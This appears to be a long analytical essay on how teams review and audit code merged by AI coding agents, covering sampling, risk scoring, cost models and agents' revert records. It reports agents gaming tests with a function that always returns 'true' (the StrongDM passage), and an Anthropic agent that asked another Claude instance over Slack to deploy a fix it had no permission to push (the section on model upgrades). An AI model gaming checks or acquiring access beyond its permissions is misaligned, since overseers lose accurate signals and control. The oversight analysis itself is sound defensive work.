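Lopopolo's team comes closest to commit-then-review. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they approve. It often merges the pull request itself. People may review the change before the merge but don't have to. Lopopolo said in the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* that "most of the human review is post merge at this point". The "0% human review" in the podcast's subtitle is true only of the period before the merge.

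The agents' own review is lenient by design. At first, the coding agent acted on every comment, and some changes never reached a final version. The team then told the reviewing agents to favour merging and to raise only the more serious problems, and let the coding agent defer or reject their advice.

Lopopolo compares his position to leading a 500-person organisation, where examining every pull request would be inappropriate. He reads a "representative sample" of the code to work out where the agents need help. At Apache, a reader replied to a particular commit and its author corrected it. Lopopolo reads more to improve future changes, because the team turns what it learns into documentation and automatic checks. For example, when a missing timeout set off an alarm, he could ask Codex to add the timeout and write down a rule that all network calls must have one.

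People still decide what reaches users by creating each release and approving a smoke test, a brief check that the main functions work. The product is a desktop application, so a bad merge doesn't immediately reach its hundreds of internal users or its outside testers. Apache's vote on each release gave similar protection.

The team's speed had drawbacks. The team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop" until it gave most of that work to background agents. Lopopolo says he has often lost track of the state of the code. Someone had an agent build a tool for controlling the application during tests, and Lopopolo didn't know it existed, although his own agent was using it. The team meets for 45 minutes every day, largely to tell each other what has changed. Neither the post nor the interview gives a defect rate.

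### AI approval for low-risk changes

Other companies let AI approve changes but limit this according to risk. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, a public conversation transcribed by Willison (2026), describes how Anthropic reviews changes to its coding agent, Claude Code. An AI reviewer checks every pull request. A designated code owner also reviews critical changes to the core by hand, but for the product's "outer layers" the AI review is increasingly the only one.

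Cat Wu, one of the two team members interviewed, said it took more than six months to get there. At first, people reviewed everything. When the AI reviewer seemed to be catching all the issues in particular files, the team stopped requiring human review for those files. If a change later causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases that future versions of the reviewer must pass.

This is a sensible way to extend trust, but the evidence gets weaker once people stop reading the code. While the team was reviewing the same files as the program, it could compare its findings with the program's. Afterwards, the team learns of a missed fault only if the fault causes a problem or someone happens to notice it.

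| Team | Merged without a human reviewer | What still needs a person | Reverts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, in Willison | Changes to "outer layers", share not given | Critical changes to the core, and areas with a code owner | Not given |
| Assembled, in Wang | 43% of merges in the three weeks after launch | Changes of 1,000 lines or more, new architectural patterns, and risky areas such as authentication, billing and permissions | 0.8% of all pull requests, unchanged |
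| Vercel | 58% of pull requests in one codebase | Changes labelled high risk, changes to 100 or more files, protected parts of the code | None of 671 |
| Intercom | Over 19% of pull requests | Changes the AI reviewer won't approve; it tells authors to split large ones | None in a pilot of just over 100 |

At Assembled, two AI reviewers from different companies, Codex and Claude Code, examine each change separately. A third agent reads both reviews and applies the approval policy, which also requires evidence that the change works, such as a screenshot. The median review takes eight minutes. Merges rose to 2.4 times the level before agents, and throughput of large changes, most of which people still reviewed, rose 3.5 times. Wang attributes this to reviewers being able to concentrate once the small changes had left their queue. Bugs reported each week fell by 27%, but Wang warns that the period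 was too short to be conclusive because users often report bugs late.

Engineers at Assembled soon began to shape their work to fit the policy. This had good effects, such as smaller changes with better evidence, but it also gave people a reason to look for gaps in the policy. The company tracks each engineer's approval rate, partly to see whether anyone is gaming the system. It also audits approvals, daily at first and later less often, so people check some AI-approved changes afterwards, though Wang doesn't say how many.

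In Vercel's system, a language model is given the change, its title and its description, and labels the change high or low risk. The system then approves low-risk changes automatically. As Vercel describes it, the model assesses how much damage a change could do, and Vercel doesn't mention it checking for bugs. A broken documentation page could therefore be correctly labeled low risk and merged. For low-risk changes, this is close to having no review, which is less than the term "AI approval" suggests.

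The labels are also imperfect. The model labelled 8% of security changes and 7% of data integrity changes as low risk, though some of these may still have required human review because they touched protected code.

Vercel reports that it reverted none of its 671 unreviewed low-risk changes and two of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. Two reverts are too few to show a difference in either direction. Engineers could also request a review, and they may have done so for the changes they were least sure about.

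Intercom's most striking figures are even weaker evidence about AI approval. It reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of those written by people, but this comparison is based on who wrote the code, not who approved it. Agents drove over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, while only about 19% went through on AI approval alone, so roughly four fifths of the agents' changes must have gone through some other way. People may also have kept the hardest work for themselves. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* raises a related worry that as AI approves more of the easy changes, the ones left for people will look worse.

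### Honeycomb's growth with human approval

Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, more than doubled its merges while still requiring human approval. On its busiest weekdays, merges rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. The company accepts no change on AI approval alone, and a human reviewer must approve even the work of its autonomous bot, which wrote 70 of the changes merged in four weeks of June.

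Honeycomb is still useful evidence about the safeguards that merging first would need. Honeycomb's *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* describes hourly releases that carry about 70 changes on a typical workday. Engineers revert one to three of those changes, and recovery takes less than an hour. They also put changes behind feature flags, which let them turn off one feature without removing its code.

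These safeguards shortened failures but didn't stop them becoming more frequent. Incidents at Honeycomb rose 2.9 times, from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 53 in the second quarter of 2026, while pull requests rose about 2.5 times. Honeycomb reports no spectacular failure caused by AI, but says the extra incidents strained the teams that handled them. A company that merged before review would presumably have at least as many incidents.

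Honeycomb's experience also weakens the claim that human approval can't keep up. *Embracing the Code Review Bottleneck* reports that one team there put more effort into human review of AI-generated code and found that its speed held up and people shared more knowledge. But Honeycomb averaged about 42 merges per weekday in June, which is less than one for each of the at least 70 engineers who had used AI to write code. Lopopolo's engineers at OpenAI had reached five to ten each per day by January 2026. Human approval before merging may therefore be practical at Honeycomb's rate but impossible at OpenAI's.

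### What review is supposed to check

In *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, software developer Paul Bakker (2026) argues that teams shouldn't treat review as "a gate to check if someone did their job". In his view, the developer who opens a pull request is responsible for it, however much of it an agent wrote, and should already have tested it and had agents look for bugs. Colleagues should spend their time on decisions that matter, such as the name of a new public interface or the risks of changing a default setting. If a change raises no such question, the team can merge it without further review, provided that people trust each other and the automated checks are good enough.

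Bakker's argument is the closest of these to Apache's original reasoning because it relies on trust in a person. That person needn't know every line but must do a lot of work to understand the change's effects and risks, so the argument doesn't extend to an agent that picks up a bug report and merges a fix while nobody is watching.

Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, goes further and expects programmers to give up reviewing code. Many of them first insisted that they would always write their own code, then handed the writing to AI and insisted that they would always review it. Martin works under the rule "I will not read a line of this code", and relies on automatic checks for the mistakes agents typically make, reviews by several models, and repeated rounds of correction. He writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished software as a user would. For a service that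 reports American football scores, he would check that the scores match the real games and arrive quickly.

The analogy has a weakness, which Martin partly accepts. When programmers stopped writing code by hand, human review remained as a safeguard, but now that safeguard would have to change too. Trying the software as a user is a good way to find a wrong score, but a much poorer way to find a security hole or a design that will make next year's work harder. Martin concedes that it isn't safe to stop reading code and that teams will lose a way of learning about their own software, but he accepts these drawbacks in exchange for speed.

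StrongDM, a security software company, has made the same idea a rule for its AI team: "Code must not be reviewed by humans". McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, explains that ordinary tests weren't enough because agents took shortcuts to pass them, such as writing a function that always returned "true". The team now writes scenarios describing what users should be able to do, and often stores them outside the codebase. It runs the scenarios against working imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, and a language model judges what fraction of the results would satisfy a user. McCarthy gives no defect or incident figures. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the approach inverts how responsibility for software is assigned.

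### How far to trust the companies' reports

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell coding agents, and Honeycomb, which sells the kind of monitoring it recommends. Companies are also less likely to write about experiments that went badly.

Even if every figure is right, the successes cover a narrower range of changes than the headlines suggest. All four companies in the table exclude some changes from AI approval, and Assembled and Vercel exclude sensitive areas such as authentication. Their results support merging a new button colour or an extra test without a human reading it, but provide almost no evidence about doing the same for a change to the billing system. StrongDM makes no such exceptions, but it reports no outcomes.

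The best outside check is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The load on each reviewer doubled, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved without commenting. Yet the rates of reverts and fixes after merging stayed flat. This supports the claim that a company can reduce human attention without an obvious rise in faults. But the rates might also stay flat if fewer people were looking for faults, at least until the missed ones caused trouble.

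Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) gives less encouraging results. In data from 22,000 developers on the company's own platform, 31% more pull requests are merging without any review, and incidents per pull request have more than tripled. The incidents could have come from reviewed changes too, so the two trends don't establish that skipping review caused the increase. But they suggest that the flat revert rates at a few well-prepared companies may not be typical.

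### Whether anyone reads the code later

None of these companies reports what share of the code it merges unread is later read by a person. Lopopolo says his sample is representative but doesn't say how large it is or how he chooses it. Vercel comes closest, reporting that people voluntarily reviewed 43% of its low-risk changes and left no comments on 70% of the ones they reviewed. But reviewed changes took a median of 2.3 hours to merge, compared with 0.5 hours for the others, which suggests that most of this reading happened before the merge.

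Data from public repositories don't settle the question either. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for people's pull requests. This suggests that developers became less willing to merge agents' work unchecked, though it doesn't show whether they read it before or after merging. The result also depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer, because for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the change.

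*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that, of 364 merged agent pull requests inspected manually, 79% had neither a visible round of feedback nor edits by a reviewer. Among the 167 from Codex, only one had either. As with Apache's unanswered commits, someone may have read them without responding.

Some maintainers still let people merge code without anyone else's approval but rarely allow this for agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares pull requests from people and agents in five repositories, where almost all the agent pull requests came from Devin. Among pull requests that nobody other than the author had approved, 61% of those from people were merged, usually by the author, compared with 12% of those from agents. Once a third party had approved, projects merged about 95% of both.

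Deferred review may not happen unless a team enforces it. A pull request that needs approval holds up its author, who will remind the reviewer. After a merge, nobody is waiting for the review, and the agents have already produced more changes to read. A team that merges agents' code first could make later review compulsory, as LLVM's older policy did, and publish how many merged changes are still unreviewed and how old the oldest one is. If both numbers rise every week, the team no longer practises commit-then-review.

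## The case for auditing a sample of merged changes

If changes arrive faster than people can read them, some will stay unread whatever the official policy is. In a sampled audit, the team accepts this and deliberately chooses which changes people read. It merges agents' changes first, picks some for close review, and uses the findings to decide how much freedom the agents should have. Lopopolo's reading of a "representative sample" at OpenAI and Assembled's checks on its AI approvals are early versions of this approach.

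Many developers accept the premise. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 45% of 377 surveyed engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI review sponsored that survey.

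### A simulation from before coding agents

Auditing merged code makes sense only if reviewing after the merge is reasonable. *Comparing pre-commit reviews and post-commit reviews using process simulation* (Baum, Kortum and colleagues, 2017) compares reviewing before and after the commit using a discrete event simulation, a program that jumps from one scheduled event to the next, such as a developer finishing a task or a reviewer becoming free. The study modelled certain agile development processes under varied circumstances. The better policy depended on the context, but in many situations the study found no difference that would matter in practice.

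The researchers had no real-world measurements for a large share of the simulation's inputs, according to Tobias B. (2016) in *Review before or after code commit, which is better?*, a comment on a question-and-answer site that is apparently by Baum himself. Their main check was to show the model to practitioners, two of whom went through it in detail. He adds that they probably wouldn't have built a model at all if they'd had better data.

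The result is still evidence that code review can be worth doing after the merge. But Baum and colleagues compared review before a merge with review after it, so their finding offers little guidance on leaving most of the code unread.

### What each policy costs

A small cost model can cover that case too. The numbers below are illustrative and describe two imaginary codebases. The codebases differ in their defect rate and in the cost of catching a defect late, which are also the values most in dispute for agents.

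| Symbol | Meaning | Internal tool | Billing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that a change contains a serious defect | 2% | 10% |
| *r* | Chance that a review catches the defect | 50% | 50% |
| *c* | Cost of one review | $40 | $40 |
| *w* | Cost of making a change wait for approval | $20 | $20 |
| *d + u* | Harm done, plus the cost of undoing it, when a review after merge catches the defect | $300 | $3,000 |
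| *H* | Harm when review misses the defect | $5,000 | $5,000 |

(The letters *c* and *r* have different meanings here than in the earlier inequality for approval.)

Under approval before merge, the team pays for a review and a wait on every change, and it suffers the full harm from any defect the reviewer misses. The average cost per change is

*c + w + p(1 − r)H*

Under review after merge, people read a share *s* of the changes. The chance of catching a given defect is *sr*, because somebody has to pick the change and then also has to spot the problem. If they do, the team pays *d + u*, and otherwise it suffers *H*. The average cost per change is

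*sc + p[sr(d + u) + (1 − sr)H]*

| Policy | Internal tool | Billing system |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before merge | $110 | $310 |
| Review of every change after merge | $93 | $440 |
| Review of a random 10% after merge | $99.30 | $494 |
| No human review | $100 | $500 |

The earlier inequality implies that approval costs *w − pr(d + u)* more than full review afterwards. For the internal tool, waiting costs $20 and prevents an average of $3 in temporary harm and repairs, so approval costs $17 more. In the billing system, the same wait prevents $150, so approval costs $130 less.

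The 10% sample is never the cheapest option in the table because the total cost is a straight line in *s*, so its lowest point is at one end. Each extra review after merge costs *c* and saves an average of *pr(H − d − u)*, and in a random sample, the hundredth review saves as much on average as the first. The team should therefore read every change if a review saves more than it costs, and none if it saves less. For the internal tool, a review costs $40 and saves an average of $47. The two would be equal at a defect rate of about 1.7%, and below that rate, reading nothing would be cheapest.

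A random sample therefore needs another justification. The team may have too few reviewers to read everything, or it may want to learn how good the agent's work is. An audit might also make operators more careful, if someone is held accountable for the problems it finds.

### When reviewers are scarce

Suppose agents produce 500 changes a day for the internal tool and people can properly read 50. Requiring approval before the merge would hold back the other 450. Reading a random 50 after the merge lets all 500 through, but each review gains the team only $7, or $350 a day. This poor return could easily disappear. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. If the cost of a review rose by the same proportion, the gain would fall from $7 to about $2.

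For the billing system, reviewing a change after merge gains the team $60 compared with not reading it, while reviewing it before merge gains $190. A team with too few people to read every billing change should therefore first assign them to review changes before merge. If merging the rest unread is too risky, the team has to slow the agents down.

Advocates of sampling also hope that people will review a few changes better than they would review many. In the model, the number of defects caught depends on *s* multiplied by *r*. Ten hours allows six minutes for each of 100 changes or half an hour for each of 20. If the short reviews catch 10% of defects and the long ones 50%, both plans catch a tenth of all defects. Concentrating on a few changes helps only if the catch rate rises more than proportionally with reading time.

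A review of agents' code may well need a minimum amount of time to be useful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 55% of developers had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes written by agents, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code. A reviewer might need ten minutes just to understand what such a change affects, so a six-minute review would be nearly useless. A team could test this by planting the same defects in changes for hurried and unhurried reviewers.

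### What a sample can reveal

A sample is more useful for estimating how common defects are than for removing them. Suppose reviewers who never miss anything read 300 randomly chosen changes and find no defects. If 1% of all changes were defective, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the team can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no defects, the 95% upper limit on the defect rate is three divided by the number of changes read.

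This limit depends on how many changes people read, and hardly at all on how many the team merged. A team learns about as much from 300 reviews whether it merged 3,000 changes or 300,000. Sampling therefore suits companies where agents are very productive, because the share of changes that people need to read shrinks as the total grows.

Reviewers miss some defects. If they catch half of them, 300 clean reviews show only that the true rate is below about 2%. So the team also needs to estimate *r*, which it can do roughly by having two people independently review the same changes. Say one reviewer finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 60% and a total of about 20 defects, 4 of which neither found. This works only if the reviewers tend to miss different things. If the agent's explanation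 misleads both in the same way, their findings will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low.

The two companies in the previous section that reported no reverts have very different amounts of evidence. Intercom had none in a pilot of just over 100 AI-approved changes, which is compatible with a true revert rate of almost 3%. Its AI-written backend code has an overall revert rate of 0.53%, and at that rate 100 changes would have no reverts more than half the time. So the pilot could rule out a very large increase in reverts, but not a moderate one. Vercel had no reverts in 671 changes, and calculates an upper limit of 0.6% for the true rate.

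Both companies counted reverts, and a team reverts a change only after somebody has noticed a problem. In an audit, people look for problems in code that hasn't yet caused trouble. So 300 clean audits are better evidence than 300 changes without a revert, even though the arithmetic is the same.

Random audits are poor at finding rare faults. If one change in a thousand contains a particular kind of security hole and reviewers spot it half the time, the team needs about 6,000 reviews for a 95% chance of finding one example. At 50 reviews a day, that takes 120 working days. If agents produce 500 changes a day, they would merge about 60 of the holes in that time. Those 50 daily reviews are a 10% sample, so any given hole has only a 5% chance of being caught. A team worried about one catastrophic change therefore can't rely on a random audit and needs approval before merging, restricted permissions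 or an automatic check for that fault.

Agents' mistakes may also come in clusters, because a model is likely to repeat an error on similar tasks. This makes each discovery more valuable, since a team that finds one missing timeout can search for the others. But it also makes a sample of similar changes less informative. Three hundred changes an agent made while renaming the same function are closer to one observation than to 300, so the sample should cover different tasks, operators and weeks.

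### Whether the information is worth buying

An audit that catches few defects can still pay for itself if it changes what the team does next. Suppose the owners of the internal tool have a new agent and don't know whether 1% or 10% of its changes have serious defects. At 1%, the best policy is to read nothing, which costs $50 per change, compared with $66.50 for reading every change after the merge. At 10%, reading nothing costs $500 per change and reading every change after the merge costs $305.

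Three hundred audits would cost $12,000. On average they would find between one and two defects if the agent is good and 15 if it is bad, so the team would almost certainly learn which kind it has. Over the next 10,000 changes, a team would save $165,000 if it stopped reading every change from a good agent, or $1.95 million if it started reading every change from a bad one and could find the reviewers.

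The example favors auditing because the two possible rates are far apart. If they were 1.5% and 2%, the team would need thousands of reviews to tell them apart and would gain very little from knowing, since both are close to the break-even point. An audit is most useful when the team is very unsure about an agent and would change its policy based on the result.

### Reading the riskiest changes

So far every change has had the same chance of selection. A team that can tell which changes are more dangerous should review those first. The benefit then no longer grows in a straight line with the number of reviews, because the earlier reviews prevent more harm than the later ones.

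Meta has built this kind of selection into RADAR, a system that approves and merges some changes without a human reviewer. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that a machine-learning model gives every change a risk score, mainly by predicting how likely it is to cause a production incident. They give the example target of flagging 10% of changes while catching 60% of those that cause incidents.

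If a score did this for serious defects in the internal tool, the flagged tenth of changes would have a defect rate of 12%, and the rest a rate of about 0.9%. Reviewers who read only the flagged changes, and caught half of the defects in them, would catch 30% of all defects, six times as many as they would by reading a random 10%. The average cost would be $75.80 per change, lower than for any policy in the table. Reviewing the remaining 90% would not be worthwhile, because each review would cost $40 and save about $21.

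However, the team knows the score before the merge, so it can read the flagged changes then. For the internal tool, approving a flagged change before the merge costs $360 on average, almost the same as the $358 for reading it afterwards. For the billing system, approval would be far cheaper. Selecting by risk therefore means returning to human approval for the most dangerous changes, as at Vercel and Assembled, and using the audit for changes that looked safe.

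How well this works depends on the score. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) compared agents' pull requests that needed a fix within 30 days of the merge with those that didn't, and found only minor differences in the information available at merge time. It cites another model, which uses the code itself as input and predicts later modifications with an AUC of 0.671. Given one change that people later modified and one that they didn't, that model ranks the modified one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Selecting changes with a score like that is better than selecting them at random, but it would still classify many of the bad ones as low-risk.

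Financial auditors similarly combine selection by risk with random sampling. They often examine all the largest transactions and sample the rest. In one common method, every dollar has the same chance of selection, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. Auditors have an advantage because every invoice shows its amount. A software team has to guess from a score how dangerous a change is, and a one-line change to a permission check may be more dangerous than a thousand lines of new tests.

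### Checking changes that look safe

If people read only high-risk changes, they don't learn whether the low-risk label is right. A risk model trained on past incidents may also miss kinds of faults that haven't yet caused an incident, or whose incidents nobody traced back to them. The remedy is to have people review a small random sample of all low-risk changes, chosen after the merge so that nobody can prepare for the review.

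Suppose agents merge 10,000 changes in a month, and the risk score flags 1,000 of them. The team reads 200 of the flagged changes and finds 24 defects, and reads 300 of the other 9,000 and finds 2. It has found defects in 5.2% of what it read, but this overstates the general rate because it deliberately read a larger share of the risky changes. Weighting each group by its size (12% of 1,000 plus 0.67% of 9,000) gives an estimate of 180 defects, or 1.8% of all changes. A third of those are in the unflagged group, where they would be easy to forget because each change is so unlikely to contain one.

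*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* gives the clearest published description of such an audit for agents' code. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, says in it that the company's AI, Claude, writes about 80% of the code merged there. The company divides its code by risk. Some entire codebases still require human approval, while AI reviewers can approve changes elsewhere. Anthropic logs each AI approval with its reasoning, and people review a "risk-weighted sample". Clinton warns that the whole structure degrades if no one samples the agents' decisions.

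Clinton doesn't say how large the sample is, how often people disagree with the AI's approval, or what happens when they do. "Risk-weighted" could mean that low-risk changes are rarely sampled or never sampled, and the audit can test whether the low-risk label is accurate only if some are sampled. He does report a figure that bears on how much the AI reviewers miss: Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. This is a hard test, since all of these bugs had already got past whatever checks existed at the time, but the result still leaves many bugs for a human audit to look for.

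Meta has published more results but describes no random human check of the changes that RADAR merges without human review. Some changes by human authors can be merged immediately and reviewed by a person afterwards, as in the original form of commit-then-review. The lowest-risk changes by human authors and qualifying changes by AI need no human review at all. RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes, of which Meta had merged over 331,000. Adams and colleagues report that the reviewed changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the rate of production incidents.

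The comparison shows that Meta is good at picking safe changes, but it doesn't show that human review of them would have been useless. RADAR accepts only changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents however they are reviewed. With a score as good as the one in Meta's example, the unflagged 90% would cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged 10%, even if nobody reviewed either group. Domain experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. But incidents are only one kind of harm, and a random audit could have shown how often RADAR merged wrong code that hadn't yet caused one.

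Some evidence takes so little work to check that sampling is unnecessary. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied 786 changes merged at a London financial technology startup over twelve weeks. A program checked GitHub's records to see whether another account had approved the exact version merged, and whether a required test had passed on that version before the merge. It needed only about a thousand requests to GitHub, so a team could run it regularly. The program found merges that the company's controls had missed, including some made after a script falsely recorded that a test had passed.

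Manji reserved the random hand checks for a step where the program might be wrong, matching agents' commands to the approvals and merges they produced. All 15 sampled approvals were correct, as were 14 of 15 merges. This is reassuring but imprecise, since even a perfect score on 15 items is compatible with an error rate of up to about 18%. Accurate records also don't show whether the code was any good, so this kind of check frees human reviewers to read code but can't replace them.

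### Deciding in advance what a bad sample means

An audit protects the codebase only if bad results have consequences. Manufacturers have a standard method for this called acceptance sampling. An inspector draws a fixed number of items from a batch and rejects the whole batch if more than a certain number are defective. Both numbers are set before the inspection, so the manufacturer can't dismiss a poor result as bad luck.

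The owners of the internal tool could adopt a rule that the agent can no longer merge without approval if reviewers find six or more serious defects in 300 audited changes. If reviewers catch half of the defects, an agent with a true defect rate of 1% would fail less than 1% of the time, and an agent with a rate of 10% would pass less than 1% of the time. The rule is much less reliable for rates in between. An agent with a defect rate of 3%, well above the break-even point of 1.7%, would still pass about 70% of the time.

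A team should stop the agent as soon as reviewers find the sixth defect, even if they haven't finished all 300 reviews. If people read a random 10% of the changes, an agent with a 10% defect rate would merge about 1,200 before reviewers found the sixth defect. About 120 of those changes would be defective, and 114 would still be in the shared code. People therefore also have to go back over what the agent has already merged, starting with changes similar to the ones that failed.

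Like a team of coding agents, a factory that produces goods continuously has no natural batches. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a sampling plan for such factories in 1943. Inspectors check every item until a set number in a row have no defects, then check only a random fraction. As soon as they find a defect, they go back to checking everything.

Applied to code, the plan would start every agent under full review and reduce review as its record improved. With a required run of 100 clean changes and a 10% sample after that, people would read about 15% of changes if one in 200 had a defect they could find, 46% if one in 50 did, and nearly all of them if one in ten did. A bad result would suddenly create a lot of reading for a team that was sampling because it had too few reviewers. The team would have to limit the agent's merges to what people could read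 until the agent had completed another clean run.

The stopping rules that companies have published are mostly triggered by visible problems. Vercel decided in advance to end its trial if the revert rate exceeded 5.1% (three times the codebase's normal rate), if deployment rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the team's opinion of the trial turned negative. Deciding this beforehand was sensible, but the revert limit was loose for low-risk changes. Only 0.39% of the low-risk changes that people reviewed were reverted, so the unreviewed ones could have been reverted more than ten times as often without exceeding the limit. Vercel also judged the results against a stricter 1% limit, which they met.

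Meta's rules are more precise about what to restrict. Much of the AI-written code that enters RADAR comes from "runbooks", standing instructions for a particular kind of job, such as removing unused code. Each runbook must build a 60-day record of no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes. Meta caps how many changes each runbook can merge in a day, with higher limits for those with good records, and may permanently block one that causes an incident. A problem with one runbook therefore needn't stop the others.

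The same approach would work with audit findings in place of incidents. If an audit finds problems, a team could lower the agent's daily cap, restrict it to certain directories, or require approval for the type of task that went wrong. But the sample has to be large enough for each type of task. If agents do 30 types of task and the team audits 300 changes, it reviews only about ten of each, and ten clean reviews can't rule out a defect rate of 25%.

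An agent's good record also goes out of date when its underlying model changes. Clinton recounts that an Anthropic agent could investigate incidents and write fixes but had no permission to deploy them. After a model upgrade, the agent, on its own initiative, asked another instance of Claude over Slack to push a fix. A human review gate caught this. An audit of the agent's earlier work would probably not have predicted it, because the earlier model hadn't behaved that way. Anthropic already starts new AI reviewers in "shadow mode", where people must approve their comments until the reviewers have earned trust. A team that upgrades a coding agent has a similar reason to return it to full review and restart its count of clean changes.

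## Whether an agent can earn a committer's trust

Apache's developers watched a candidate for months and learned how good the candidate's code was, whether they asked before making a doubtful change, and whether they seemed to want the project to do well. This evidence still applied after the candidate became a committer, because they were the same person. A coding agent can also have a long record, but it is harder to say what that record belongs to.

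### What can change under the same name

An agent's behaviour depends on the model, the product that runs the model and gives it tools, the instructions it receives, and the operator who chooses its tasks. Any of these can change while the agent keeps its name.

The same agent can perform very differently depending on the model it uses. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tests Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, with 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The agent solved 89.4% of them with Claude Opus 5.5 and 64.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 76.4%, against 80.6% for Sonnet 5, and GPT-6 Sol solved 78.6%, against 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gaps of four or five points on 500 tasks may be partly due to chance, but a team can't assume that an agent will perform as well after a model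 upgrade as it did before.

An agent's good record may also be partly due to the developer who operates it. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests that change the files defining servers, networks and permissions. Projects merged 86.6% of those in which a developer submitted Copilot's commits, but 70.3% of those that Copilot opened itself. For Claude, the two rates were almost the same. Copilot's rates may differ because developers gave it easier tasks, corrected its code, or submitted only the work they liked.

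Many agents have little track record of their own because their commits appear under a developer's account. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits with signs of Claude Code in an October 2025 snapshot of public repositories. Searching for the agent's own account found only 3.3% of them, while most of the others could be identified by a line in the commit message.

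According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), Claude Code's co-author line includes a model identifier, such as "claude-opus-4". A project could use the identifier to keep a separate record for each model, but it would have to log the instructions and permissions itself.

Even with a well-kept record, a team has to decide how much freedom to give an agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, an agent's public history of reliability, from trust, a threshold that each delegator sets for a particular task. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch first, the main concern is whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits the patch without review, the team also needs evidence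 about how much damage a mistake would do and whether the agent will behave consistently.

### How quickly a record can build

The best argument for trusting agents sooner than people is that agents produce so much evidence so quickly. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes a developer who submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, after submitting 176 without an agent in the previous three years. At that pace, an agent would supply enough changes for a 300-change audit in less than a week, while a candidate at Apache usually needed more than six months.

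Teams can also test agents in ways that would be impossible with volunteers. A team can give an agent the same task 50 times, or have two versions of the agent repeat a hundred tasks from the project's history. It can plant a trap in a private copy of the codebase and see what the agent does. Projects that use the same version with similar instructions can pool their results.

However, it takes longer to see how the changes turn out. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, only half of the fixes made within 30 days of a merge came in the first week. After three days, a team would have 164 changes and very little experience of using them. Those changes may also be less varied than three years of a person's work. Li and colleagues found that agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to change the complexity of the code.

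### Revert rates for five agents

Obada Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* compares the records of individual agents. It covers 33,596 pull requests by agents and 4,027 by people. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. For each one, Kraishan collected later commits to the file it had changed most and checked their messages for wording typical of a revert.

| Author | Pull requests | Share merged | Revert rate within 90 days | Odds of a revert relative to people (95% interval) |
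|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |

Compared with people's changes, projects reverted Codex's about half as often and Devin's somewhat more often. The revert rates for the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from people's. Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code. None of the agents' changes needed more follow-up commits per changed line than people's. Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that often indicate a security problem, such as a password written into the code. These appeared in 2.9% of agents'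 pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its pull requests were also far larger.

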